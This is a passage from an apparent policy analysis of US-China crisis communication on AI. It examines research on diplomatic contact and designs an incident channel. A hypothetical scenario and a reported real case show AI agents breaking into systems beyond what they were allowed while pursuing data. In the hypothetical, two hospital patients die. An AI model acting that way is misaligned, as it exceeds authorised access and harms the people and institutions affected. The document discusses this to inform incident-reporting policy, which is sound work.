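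Reluctance to offend is harder to detect because the only evidence is measures a government did not take. Reuters reported in May 2023 that the State Department had held back export controls and human-rights sanctions to limit the damage from the balloon affair. In 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have tried to avoid a "blow up" with China by delaying restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024. Even if Trump was right, the restraint did not last, since his administration issued the wider rule on the day he left for Asia.

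Holding back to protect a relationship is close to what supporters of contact mean by restraint, and whether it helps depends on what the other side does in return. Critics have the stronger case when a government postpones a measure it thinks necessary and gets only another meeting for it. A government can limit that risk by deciding, before the talks begin, which measures it will take regardless of how they go.

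## Whether contact causes calm or only accompanies it

Beijing cancelled its maritime talks with the American military in 2022 because Pelosi had visited Taiwan. The quarrel ended the talks, but a comparison of years with and without talks might suggest that the talks had kept relations calm. Danger can also increase contact. Kosygin and Johnson used the hotline heavily in June 1967 because a war had broken out, so the same comparison would suggest that the hotline caused trouble.

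### The selection problem

States that talk already differ from those that don't, which statisticians call a selection problem. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, writes that governments enter negotiations that are likely to succeed or that a threat has made necessary, and that they open embassies where trade is promising and close them when relations sour. *The Determinants of Diplomatic Dyads* adds that governments use diplomatic ties to threaten, reward or punish each other, so a government may close an embassy as a tactic in a dispute.

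A hypothetical example shows how far a simple comparison can mislead. Suppose 50 pairs of states are calm and 50 are tense. Without regular contact, a calm pair has a 4 percent chance of a crisis each year and a tense pair has a 20 percent chance. Contact cuts each risk by a quarter.

| Which pairs keep up contact | Average risk with contact | Average risk without | What contact seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
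| 40 calm, 10 tense | 5.4% | 16.8% | Cut the risk by about two thirds |
| 10 calm, 40 tense | 12.6% | 7.2% | Raise the risk by three quarters |

Contact has the same benefit in both rows. To measure its effect, a researcher needs cases where contact changed for reasons unrelated to how well the two states were getting on.

### What happens when an American ambassador leaves

The US State Department moves its ambassadors about every three years whether or not relations are good. Malis uses this routine to estimate what happens when an embassy temporarily has no ambassador.

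Malis argues that nobody else in the American government cares as much about good relations with a country as the ambassador posted there. After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000, for example, FBI agents arrived in force. Barbara Bodine, the ambassador, demanded that they come in smaller numbers with smaller weapons, and eventually barred their chief investigator from the country. When an ambassador leaves, an acting official runs the embassy. Malis argues that this official has less influence in Washington and so can promise the host government less.

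Malis counts militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another without going to war. Between 1960 and 2010, such disputes with the United States began in 3.3 percent of the years when the American ambassador to a country changed or the post was vacant, and in 1.0 percent of other years. Leaving out countries that did not have normal relations with the United States reduces the first figure to 1.9 percent and hardly changes the second. More than half of the apparent effect therefore came from countries whose relations with the United States had already broken down or had never been established.

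The remaining gap could still mislead, because a president may recall an ambassador in protest or keep one in place because trouble is coming. Malis therefore looks at whether a new ambassador had arrived three years earlier. An arrival raises the chance of a turnover three years later by about 25 percentage points, and the chance of a new dispute in that later year by a little over half a percentage point. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of the turnover itself, an increase of 2.2 percentage points in the yearly risk of a dispute. Using the same method, Malis estimates that a turnover reduces American exports to the country by about 10 percent.

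These estimates are much larger than those from an ordinary regression, which adjusts for trade, alliances, military strength and similar factors but uses all turnovers, whatever their cause. The regression gives 0.9 points for disputes and 2.3 percent for exports. Malis offers two explanations. Officials may avoid leaving a post empty when a vacancy would do the most harm, which would make the regression understate the damage. Or the countries that follow the three-year schedule most closely may be the ones where an ambassador matters most.

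The method would fail if officials timed appointments with later disputes in mind. Malis checks the years just before and just after the scheduled departure and finds no effect in either. It seems unlikely that officials would time an appointment around a dispute exactly three years away.

The weaker point is the small number of disputes, which began in only 86 of the sample's 6,279 country-years. The margin of error around the 2.2-point estimate runs from almost nothing to more than 4 points. Malis's examples need the same caution. Three of the four militarised disputes between the United States and Canada from 1979 to 1997, all over fishing, coincided with a change of American ambassador. But about 43 percent of all country-years include such a change, so if that rate applied to Canada, at least three of the four disputes would coincide with one by chance about one time in five.

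Gertz (2018), in *Commercial Diplomacy and Political Risk*, supports the finding with evidence that American investors were significantly more likely to begin arbitration against a foreign government when the US ambassador's post there was vacant. Gertz assumes that American domestic politics caused the vacancies. This is a stronger assumption than Malis makes, since he thinks the length of a vacancy may also reflect how much Washington cares about the country.

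### Where the embassy results apply

When an ambassador leaves, the embassy stays open and its staff keep their files and telephones. Half of all vacancies last less than about three and a half months. The rise in disputes during turnover therefore suggests that institutional continuity is not enough and that a government also needs a counterpart who can get things done in their own capital.

Malis's account of Peru illustrates this. General Juan Velasco's military government took power in October 1968 and seized an American oil company's refinery. When Velasco first met Ambassador John Wesley Jones, he was eager to explain himself. By their next meeting, Richard Nixon had become president, Jones was on his way out, and Velasco would not discuss the substance of the disputes with him. In February 1969 the Peruvian navy fired on two American fishing boats and seized them. Nixon soon appointed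 a personal representative to negotiate, as the Peruvians had wanted. But Jones's departure coincided with other changes that winter. Peru had a new American president to test and faced an April deadline after which Washington would cut its aid.

The study's results apply least to great powers. In his *Supplemental Appendix*, Malis reports that the countries behind his main estimate are militarily weaker than average, and that American presidents visit them about half as often. No American ambassador to the Soviet Union after the Second World War served a standard three-year term, so US-Soviet disputes do not account for the result. Malis also doubts that any ambassador could have had much influence on that relationship. Malis and Thrall (2025) explain such differences by arguing that supervising officials takes leaders time and effort, so officials' own preferences and abilities matter most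 where supervision is hardest.

China gets a lot of presidential attention, so a change of ambassador in Beijing probably matters less than one in Lima. But officials still have some discretion on AI, because no president will read every report of a misbehaving software agent, and whoever handles the minor reports will decide which ones become disputes. If Malis is right, officials whose whole job was the incident channel would defend it inside their own government. The Treasury, which has a part in the chip rules, has other goals to weigh against the channel.

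An official devoted to the AI channel might also argue against a security measure that Washington needed, in order to protect relations with the rival state. Bodine's dispute with the FBI was similarly about how much an investigation should give way to relations with Yemen.

### Whether rivals answer in kind

Other researchers have tried to measure reciprocity directly. They use event data, for which people or computer programs go through news reports, record each act of one government towards another, and score it from very hostile to very cooperative. The researchers add up each side's scores by week or month, then test whether one side's conduct helps predict the other's next moves after allowing for the other's own past conduct.

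*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) applied this approach to forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Goldstein and Freeman found both reciprocity and a good deal of bureaucratic routine, meaning that each government tended to carry on as it had before. They argue that cooperative initiatives combined with reciprocal responses can draw cooperation from a rival. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (Goldstein 1995) used the results to build a model of US-Chinese relations.

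Reciprocity seems to extend beyond the great powers. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) found it to be widespread among twelve pairs of states and other parties in the region. *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (Goldstein and Pevehouse, 1997) studied weekly data on the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 and found reciprocal responses among several patterns. It also tested for the opposite pattern, which it calls bullying, where one side takes a concession as permission to push harder and backs off when it meets force. Friendly gestures would make such a rival more aggressive, so a government needs to know whether its rival reciprocates or bullies before it offers any.

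Even where reciprocity exists, it may do as much harm as good. Suppose each side returns half of whatever it last received. One hostile act then adds up to two acts' worth of hostility (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each side returns four fifths, the total is five. Concessions multiply in the same way. Anything that makes rivals more responsive therefore amplifies whatever happens first, which in AI could be an accident.

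Event data leave out private exchanges, which include most of the communication through a working channel. Scoring trade agreements and air strikes on a single scale also requires some arbitrary choices. And when two governments react to the same outside event at different speeds, one can appear to be responding to the other.

The case for lasting contact has a further gap. The event studies measure how strongly rivals respond to each other, but the second premise needs evidence that they respond more constructively when they have regular contact. Washington and Beijing had no full diplomatic relations until 1979, so much of the US-Chinese record that Goldstein and Freeman studied comes from years without embassies. Comparing responses before and after 1979 would help, but the two governments also became partners against Moscow in the 1970s, which could explain any improvement just as well.

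### Repeated contact and repeated confrontation

Rivals also learn about each other through repeated crises, and what they learn often makes them more aggressive. In *When Will They Ever Learn?*, Leng (1983) studied six pairs of states that had each gone through three successive crises, and found that a government that had done badly in one crisis tended to bargain more coercively in the next. Leng argues that leaders judge a crisis by its outcome and believe that outcomes depend on showing power and resolve, so if they lost, they conclude that they were too soft.

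In *Crisis Learning Games*, Leng (1988) reports the same tendency among evenly matched states and uses game theory to show why it is likely to turn out badly. One problem is clear even without game theory, since both governments can come away from a crisis feeling that they gave up too much, and both will then start the next one more harshly.

Leng later examined the long rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. Together they produced twelve major crises and seven wars in the 25 years after the Second World War. In *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises*, he found that the lessons leaders drew most often led to tactics that increased hostility and the likelihood of war. In a 2002 statistical study of serial crises, the political scientists Michael Colaresi and William Thompson likewise found that repeated crises between the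 same states tend to become more dangerous.

These studies have a selection problem too. A pair of states entered Leng's 1983 sample only if it had three crises, so rivals that learned restraint from their first crisis and avoided a third could not appear in it. The sample is small, with six pairs of three crises each giving only twelve steps from one crisis to the next. And states with an especially bitter dispute will tend to have more crises and worse ones, even if they learn nothing from them.

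Still, the findings suggest that not all experience of a rival should be treated as contact. Officials who meet between crises learn how the other side behaves when little is at stake, and can ask it to explain its actions. Leaders in a confrontation learn mainly which threats worked. A long rivalry usually includes both kinds of experience. India and Pakistan may have learned restraint from the weekly calls between their officers, but they learned escalation more strongly from their crises. India responded to an attack in 2016 with a ground raid just across the line of control and to one in 2019 with an air strike inside Pakistan, and the fighting of 2025 was heavier still.

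What happens between crises may also matter. *Precrisis military hostility and escalation in international crises* treats military hostility before a crisis as an indicator of how that crisis will unfold. Contact between crises could help if it reduced this hostility, or if it let both sides discuss the last crisis before each settled on its own lesson. The Cuban missile crisis looked like a victory for firmness partly because Kennedy kept secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Americans who knew only the public terms drew a stronger lesson in favor of firmness than the full terms supported.

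Leng (1993), in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, finds that reciprocity can succeed during a crisis under certain conditions. A government does better if it shows resolve before offering cooperation, combines firmness with flexibility, and states its intentions openly. Washington roughly followed this order in the 2015 cyber dispute, bringing indictments and threatening sanctions before the talks. A regularly used channel is most useful for stating intentions. It does not supply resolve, and a rival that hears only friendly messages may doubt the government's resolve. However, Leng's result may arise partly because governments are more likely to try reciprocity when they already see a chance of settlement.

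Washington and Beijing have so far clashed over AI more often than they have held working meetings on it. Officials learn something about what pressure achieves from each new chip rule and each set of countermeasures. If Beijing decides that it lost the November 2026 round because it responded mildly, Leng's work suggests that it will respond more harshly in the next one.

### Summits, hotlines and the shortage of AI crises

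Summits are harder to study than ambassadors because leaders choose when to hold them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Diplomatic Strategies* (2018) compares containment with high-level negotiation in US-Soviet crises from the end of the Second World War to 1978. Presidents are more likely to negotiate when they expect the other side to negotiate too, so a difference in results might come from the crises themselves rather than from the strategy.

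Multilateral summits partly solve the problem. Governments fix the dates of the G20 and APEC meetings long in advance, so a researcher could compare tension between two countries shortly before and after them. But leaders still decide whether to meet separately at a summit, and governments may hold back hostile measures until it has passed, though the American chip rule that preceded the Shenzhen meeting shows that they do not always do so.

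The effect of hotlines is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that few pairs of rivals have them and governments often install them after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis and signed the test ban treaty soon afterwards. Relations improved over the next few years, but statistics cannot separate the effect of the hotline from that of the treaty or the memory of nearly going to war.

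Researchers have even fewer events to count for AI. Suppose the United States and China would have a 20 percent chance of an AI crisis each year without lasting contact, and that contact would cut that to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 200 years of observations with contact and 200 without. Including other pairs of countries would reduce the time needed, but few of them have the capabilities or the rivalry that make the US-China case dangerous.

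The older results can fill only part of this gap. When a navy or coast guard fires on a fishing boat, it is plainly acting for its government, and the place and time are seldom in doubt. An AI incident, however, may begin inside a private company, and nobody may know for days who caused it. The embassy study is more useful for routine inquiries, where a trusted official can get an answer before ministers take positions, and Leng's work for a second or third serious incident, when each government remembers how the last one ended.

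Washington and Beijing could produce more useful evidence by counting smaller events. An incident channel carrying two inquiries a week would yield about a hundred response times in its first year, enough to show whether answers were getting faster and how often the first explanation proved wrong. The governments could also introduce the channel in stages, for example starting with AI agents that break into computer systems and adding other kinds of incident on dates fixed in advance. Researchers could then compare the kinds of incident already covered with those not yet covered, much as Malis used the three-year rotation of ambassadors.

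## How an AI incident would unfold with and without a standing relation

No publicly known AI incident has brought two governments close to conflict, so this section relies on a hypothetical one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could trigger or prolong a war, adding, "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expects the US-Chinese incident channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

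### A hospital network fails

An American laboratory is testing an agent under reduced safeguards and has asked it for figures on hospital staffing in Chinese cities. At 2 a.m. on Saturday in China, Friday afternoon in Washington, the agent reaches a login page, finds a flaw in the software behind it and gets into a network that nine hospitals share. While searching for the figures, it overwrites a file that controls staff logins. Doctors can no longer open patient records, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and two patients die on the way. Nobody at the laboratory notices. China's leaders will meet on Monday morning to decide whether this was an attack and, if so, whether to break into an American electricity company's network in response.

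Suppose this happens in two worlds, with the same agent, the same damage and the same distrust between Washington and Beijing. In the first, the two governments have had occasional summits and little else. In the second, each government has duty officers for AI incidents, who have exchanged a notice or two every week for a year and held several joint exercises.

A standing relation hardly affects detection, because hospitals notice on their own that their computers have failed. Beijing also hears soon, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of ordinary networks four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. The relation may affect what the technicians do next. The quickest way to get the hospitals working is to wipe the servers and reinstall the software, but this destroys the traces of what the agent did. Duty officers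 who have been through an exercise know they will need those traces to check the American account of the incident, and have told local teams to copy the disks first.

By Saturday afternoon investigators have traced the commands to rented servers in Virginia, but the address doesn't show whether an intelligence agency, a criminal gang or a runaway agent sent them. Governments can fail to identify an attacker even when they recognise the tools. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature pointed to AI, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that nobody had established who was responsible. In the world with only summits, the Chinese investigators can get no further. In the world with standing staff, a Chinese officer sends the addresses and times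 to an American counterpart. The counterpart asks the few laboratories that run agents on this scale whether they recognise the activity, and by noon on Sunday one of them does.

When officials have had no practice, their first message may do the most damage. If the two governments have only held summits, the Chinese foreign ministry summons the American ambassador on Saturday evening. The ambassador asks Washington, and the intelligence agencies truthfully answer that they had nothing to do with the incident. The ambassador then sincerely but wrongly denies any American involvement. When the laboratory discovers the truth the following week, Washington has to change its story, and Chinese officials suspect that it did so only because the evidence was about to come out. Practised duty officers would instead send an agreed holding message saying that they have received the report, do not yet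 know the cause and will write again at a stated hour.

With a standing relation, the American duty officer replies on Sunday evening by naming the laboratory, confirming that it has shut the agent down, and sending the task the agent was given and a list of the commands it ran. Chinese investigators compare the list with their copies of the hospital disks. If the two countries have only summits, the American president may telephone Xi. A call is fast and flatters Xi, but the president can only repeat what the ambassador said. When China's leaders make their decision on Monday, they will have been able to check the American denial only if there is a standing relation.

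### What a denial is worth

Suppose that before hearing from Washington, Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and that a state would deny intent in 95 percent of accidents and 90 percent of attacks. A denial would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 percent to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 percent.

Now suppose a state would back its denial with checkable logs in 95 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks. If it supplies them, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to 95/(95 + 20), or 83 percent. The table changes these assumptions one at a time, starting in each case from even odds of accident and attack.

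| What Beijing receives by Monday | How often after an accident | How often after an attack | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A denial with checkable logs | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| The same, if logs are often late | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| The same, if attackers can often fake logs | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| No logs, where they usually come on time | 5% | 80% | 6% |
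| No logs, where they are often late | 60% | 80% | 43% |

A record of earlier exchanges helps mainly by making an innocent government more likely to produce the logs in time. The laboratory has to keep them in usable form, its lawyers have to release them, and an official has to know what Chinese investigators will want to see. Without practice, the logs might arrive by Monday in only 40 percent of accidents. Suppose that half of 100 incidents are accidents, and that the Chinese leadership retaliates whenever it thinks an attack is more likely than an accident. It wrongly retaliates after two or three accidents if logs follow 95 percent of them, and after 30 if logs follow only 40 percent. In both cases, 10 attacks go unanswered because the attacker supplied convincing logs.

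Practice also makes silence more suspicious. Once Beijing expects logs within two days, an accident will look to it like an almost certain attack if the laboratory can't find them. Duty officers would need a way to say that the evidence is late, and Beijing would believe them more readily if late evidence had proved genuine before.

Beijing's conclusion would also depend on how likely it thought an accident was to begin with. A denial with logs would raise an initial estimate of 20 percent to 54 percent, and one of 80 percent to 95 percent. A year of notices might raise the initial estimate by showing how often agents misbehave without orders. But most notices would concern small events, and a government planning an attack would choose when to launch it, so small events are only a rough guide to the cause of a large one.

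If leaders think that ignoring an attack is five times as bad as punishing an accident, they should hold back only when the odds of an accident are better than five to one. A denial with logs gives odds of 4.75 to one, which is slightly too low for them to hold back.

The 20 percent figure is the most open to doubt. Commands that match the hospital's disks prove that the agent did the damage, but not that nobody ordered it to. The record of the task it was given would show whether anyone had, but an attacker could fake that record. An attacker who had taken part in the exercises would know what to fake, much as Khrushchev could mislead the Kennedys through an officer they had come to trust. Laboratories could make forgery harder by giving both governments a daily digital fingerprint of their logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The fingerprint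 would expose a log that someone rewrote after the event, but not one that a laboratory had falsified from the start.

### Eighty-three days to tell an ally

The invented case assumes that the laboratory finds its agent's traces within a day and a half of the break-in, which a real incident suggests is optimistic. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the sequence below from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

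| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator hear of it | 92 |
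| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (KBIA, 2026) reports that until that briefing, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done. It dates the breach to 18 July, so even the month was unclear when the public first heard of it.

Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI had no reason to fear military retaliation. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The Australian government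 did not learn of the breach from that meeting, and it is unclear whether Altman knew of it by then.

The email's wording may have slowed the response further. It reported a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, which is how researchers normally describe a flaw in an organisation's software. Australian staff spent the next few days checking whether the flaw was real. If OpenAI had used a standard form with a field for whether the sender's own system had broken in, staff would have known at once that they were dealing with a break-in.

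The case is weaker evidence about emergencies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles describing the impact as "relatively minor", and the breach exposed no patient records, so nobody had much cause to hurry. The Australians also had not noticed the intrusion, whereas hospital staff whose computers had failed would start asking questions the same morning. Named contacts could have saved most of the nine days between the email and the news reaching the prime minister's office, but none of the 83 days before the email, when OpenAI either did not know or had not yet told anyone.

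### What the incident channel leaves open

Xi already seemed serious about creating a "red phone" for AI at Woodside in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In May 2026 a senior American official told reporters that the form of such a channel, and how official it would be, was "yet to be determined". The one-sentence announcements of September, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), did not settle either question. Bessent's speech in November, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), also left both questions open.

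Paul Triolo expects one likely trigger for an alert to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This trigger would cover the Medicare breach, while Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm would not. Xiao would also include unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly found vulnerabilities. A low threshold gives duty officers regular practice but could overwhelm them with reports. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says Britain's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A high threshold might leave the line unused for years. Two alert levels would avoid both problems: a weekly list for minor intrusions and an immediate call for anything that threatens lives or essential services.

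The threshold for notice also has to depend on something the sender can see. The laboratory in the invented case could find out that its agent had run commands on a Chinese server, but not that ambulances were turning away. If the rule required notice only of serious harm, the laboratory would have nothing to report until Beijing complained.

Governments can pass on only what companies tell them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days would be too slow for the hospital case, and a report to California might not reach the person who would call Beijing. Under these rules and China's own reporting rules, when an American agent causes the damage, Beijing will usually know about the harm well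 before Washington knows the cause.

Other governments have only begun to fill this gap. The Australian review after the Medicare breach recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Ministers accepted the recommendation, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this alone creates no duty. HeadTopics adds that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Without such protection, a laboratory that faces prosecution for an accident has a reason to prolong its investigation before telling anyone. A British bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails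 for growth* (2026) still lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI safeguards.

Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An agent's full transcript would show how an unreleased model finds and exploits flaws, which is what a rival would most like to learn. The commands the agent ran on the hospital's servers are much less sensitive, since the Chinese can recover them from their own disks, but they are also weaker evidence of intent. An inspector from a country that both sides trust could read the transcript at the laboratory and report only whether anyone had ordered the attack. METR's investigators worked similarly at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, though they needed six days.

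The response to an alert is equally unsettled. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without a common understanding of how to respond, a technical event could still look like an attack. The governments could at least agree on how soon the receiver must acknowledge an alert, when the sender must report again, and who confirms that the agent has stopped. A promise not to retaliate for 48 hours would help after an accident, but it would also shield an attacker from retaliation during that time. Neither side is likely to make that promise unless it keeps the right to defend its networks in the meantime.

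### Who knows and who decides

Even a well-designed channel needs someone at each end who understands the incident and can act on it. Few officials can do both, and the gap between expertise and authority takes a different form in each government.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the US government's experience in testing frontier models. Asia Society reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let CAISI evaluate their models, but the arrangements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. An executive order that month set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities.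 Companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

Other American agencies have authority or specialised knowledge, but not everything a crisis would require. The National Security Agency has great influence and technical skill, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to believe a foreign spy agency that said an intrusion was innocent. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Treasury has the president's confidence, but the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate everyone else. On the Saturday of the hospital failure, CAISI would probably know whom to call at the laboratory, but it could not compel that person to answer.

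China has no central agency for AI safety, and the Asia Society counts the police, the state security ministry and the armed forces among the many bodies with a stake in it. In the hospital case, the police or the security ministry would hold the disks while diplomats talked to the Americans. After the Hainan collision in 2001, most analysts believed that the army similarly controlled what the leadership knew. A security ministry that had already told Xi the incident was an attack might be reluctant to pass on logs suggesting otherwise.

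Xiao's proposed emergency contact points would be quick to set up, but they would help only if their officers could obtain information and release it. Exercises would show where they could not. An American officer who spent half an exercise waiting for permission to send a log file would have a good argument for getting that permission in advance. The officer would still have to persuade Washington, because contact with Beijing cannot give an American agency power over American companies.

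### Designs for hotlines and incident agreements

Published designs differ mainly in which failure they try to prevent. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972, and suggest marking these systems so that others can recognise them. Their proposal suits drones and robot ships that meet in open water. It would not cover a private laboratory's software inside a hospital network, but marking could be adapted if companies made their agents leave an identifier on every system they contacted. An identifier would have cut attribution in the hospital case from a day to minutes, provided the agent had not removed it and nobody had copied it.

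In *Call Me, Maybe?* (2023), a study of hotlines written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl worries both that equipment might fail during a war and that Chinese officials might not answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, addresses the equipment problem with CATALINK, a project to build a global communications system resilient enough for use in a crisis. This could matter if an AI-driven attack had disabled ordinary networks. In the hospital case, the telephones work but the person who answers knows nothing. Kelly and colleagues' call for "a habit of talking" is closer to what that case requires.

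Two older agreements are better models for the content of a notice. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty covers unexplained incidents, so a government does not have to know the cause before it calls. A similar rule would have removed OpenAI's reason for waiting. The agreement also lets either side ask the other for information, as the Chinese duty officer does in the invented case.

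The other model is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. In April of that year, Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had said anything about the explosion there two days earlier. The convention requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident whose radiation may cross a border. The duty to report depends on whether the effects could reach another country, not on how much harm they have done. An AI agreement could similarly require notice whenever an agent has entered a foreign system without permission. However, states found the rule easier to accept for radiation because other countries' instruments would detect an accident they didn't report. Nothing comparable detects a quiet intrusion, as the Australians discovered.

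### Incidents faster than diplomats

Critics can object that contact between duty officers is too slow. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, HeadTopics reports. An AI agent can break into a network in minutes, so hospital computers could be down before the two states' duty officers have begun to discuss the incident.

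This is true of the damage, but people decide whether to retaliate, and in the hospital case they have two days. The slowest parts of the real incidents were the companies' own searches, which took at least nine days for Hugging Face and up to 54 for Medicare, so even slow diplomacy could have added little delay. A channel can also limit the damage if the agent is still running. An American officer who identifies the laboratory on Sunday can have the agent shut down before it reaches a tenth hospital.

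The objection is stronger if governments let software respond to attacks automatically. A defensive system that strikes back within seconds leaves the accused state no time to deny responsibility, let alone share logs, and that state's own defences may then treat the counter-attack as a new attack. In that case, requiring a person to approve any counter-attack on a foreign network would help more than a faster telephone line.

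It is strongest when leaders have only minutes to respond, as they might if an agent disrupted the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. A practised channel might well put the two leaders in touch as quickly as Melanie Sisson recommends. But laboratories could not find the logs in time, and Chinese investigators could not check them. Xi would have only the American president's word, which changes the result of the calculation above by about one percentage point.

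## From contact among experts to official cooperation on AI safety

In the hypothetical hospital case, a good incident channel keeps a runaway agent from causing a confrontation, but two patients have already died. Rivals can make such accidents rarer by cooperating on safety in ordinary times, for example by comparing how they test models before release. Suppose ten serious AI incidents would happen in a decade, each with a 20 percent chance of causing a crisis between governments, for an average of two crises. An incident channel that halved each incident's chance of causing a crisis would cut the average to one. Safety work that halved the number of incidents would do the same, and would also prevent the harm from five incidents.

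Duty officers need orders from their governments before they can talk to their foreign counterparts, but researchers can start private discussions without such orders. Chinese and Western scientists have held such discussions on AI for several years. Researchers cannot commit their governments to anything, however, so the value of their meetings depends on whether their ideas reach people in power.

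### Terms, tests and advisers

Repeated meetings among experts can clarify what terms mean before officials have to use them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who hears an American propose talks on AI safety may think of hackers or banned political content. Shared tests help in a similar way, because two governments that measure danger differently can examine the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is.

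The most direct route from expert contact to official cooperation is through people who later advise governments. Jerome Wiesner attended a meeting of American and Soviet scientists in Moscow at the end of 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. In China, academics are often the main channel for policy ideas, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and has signed joint statements with Western scientists on extreme risks from AI. An adviser like Xue can present Chinese officials with an argument they would distrust if it came from the US government.

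### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defences

The meeting Wiesner attended was one of the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Supporters of expert contact often credit these conferences with preparing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, Jack Ruina, a recent head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defences. They argued that a defence that could stop part of an attack would lead the other side to build more missiles, and both would spend more without becoming safer. In a crisis, the defended side might also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened retaliation. This way of thinking was unfamiliar in Moscow. As late as June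 1967, Premier Kosygin responded to the same argument from the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, by saying that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors each.

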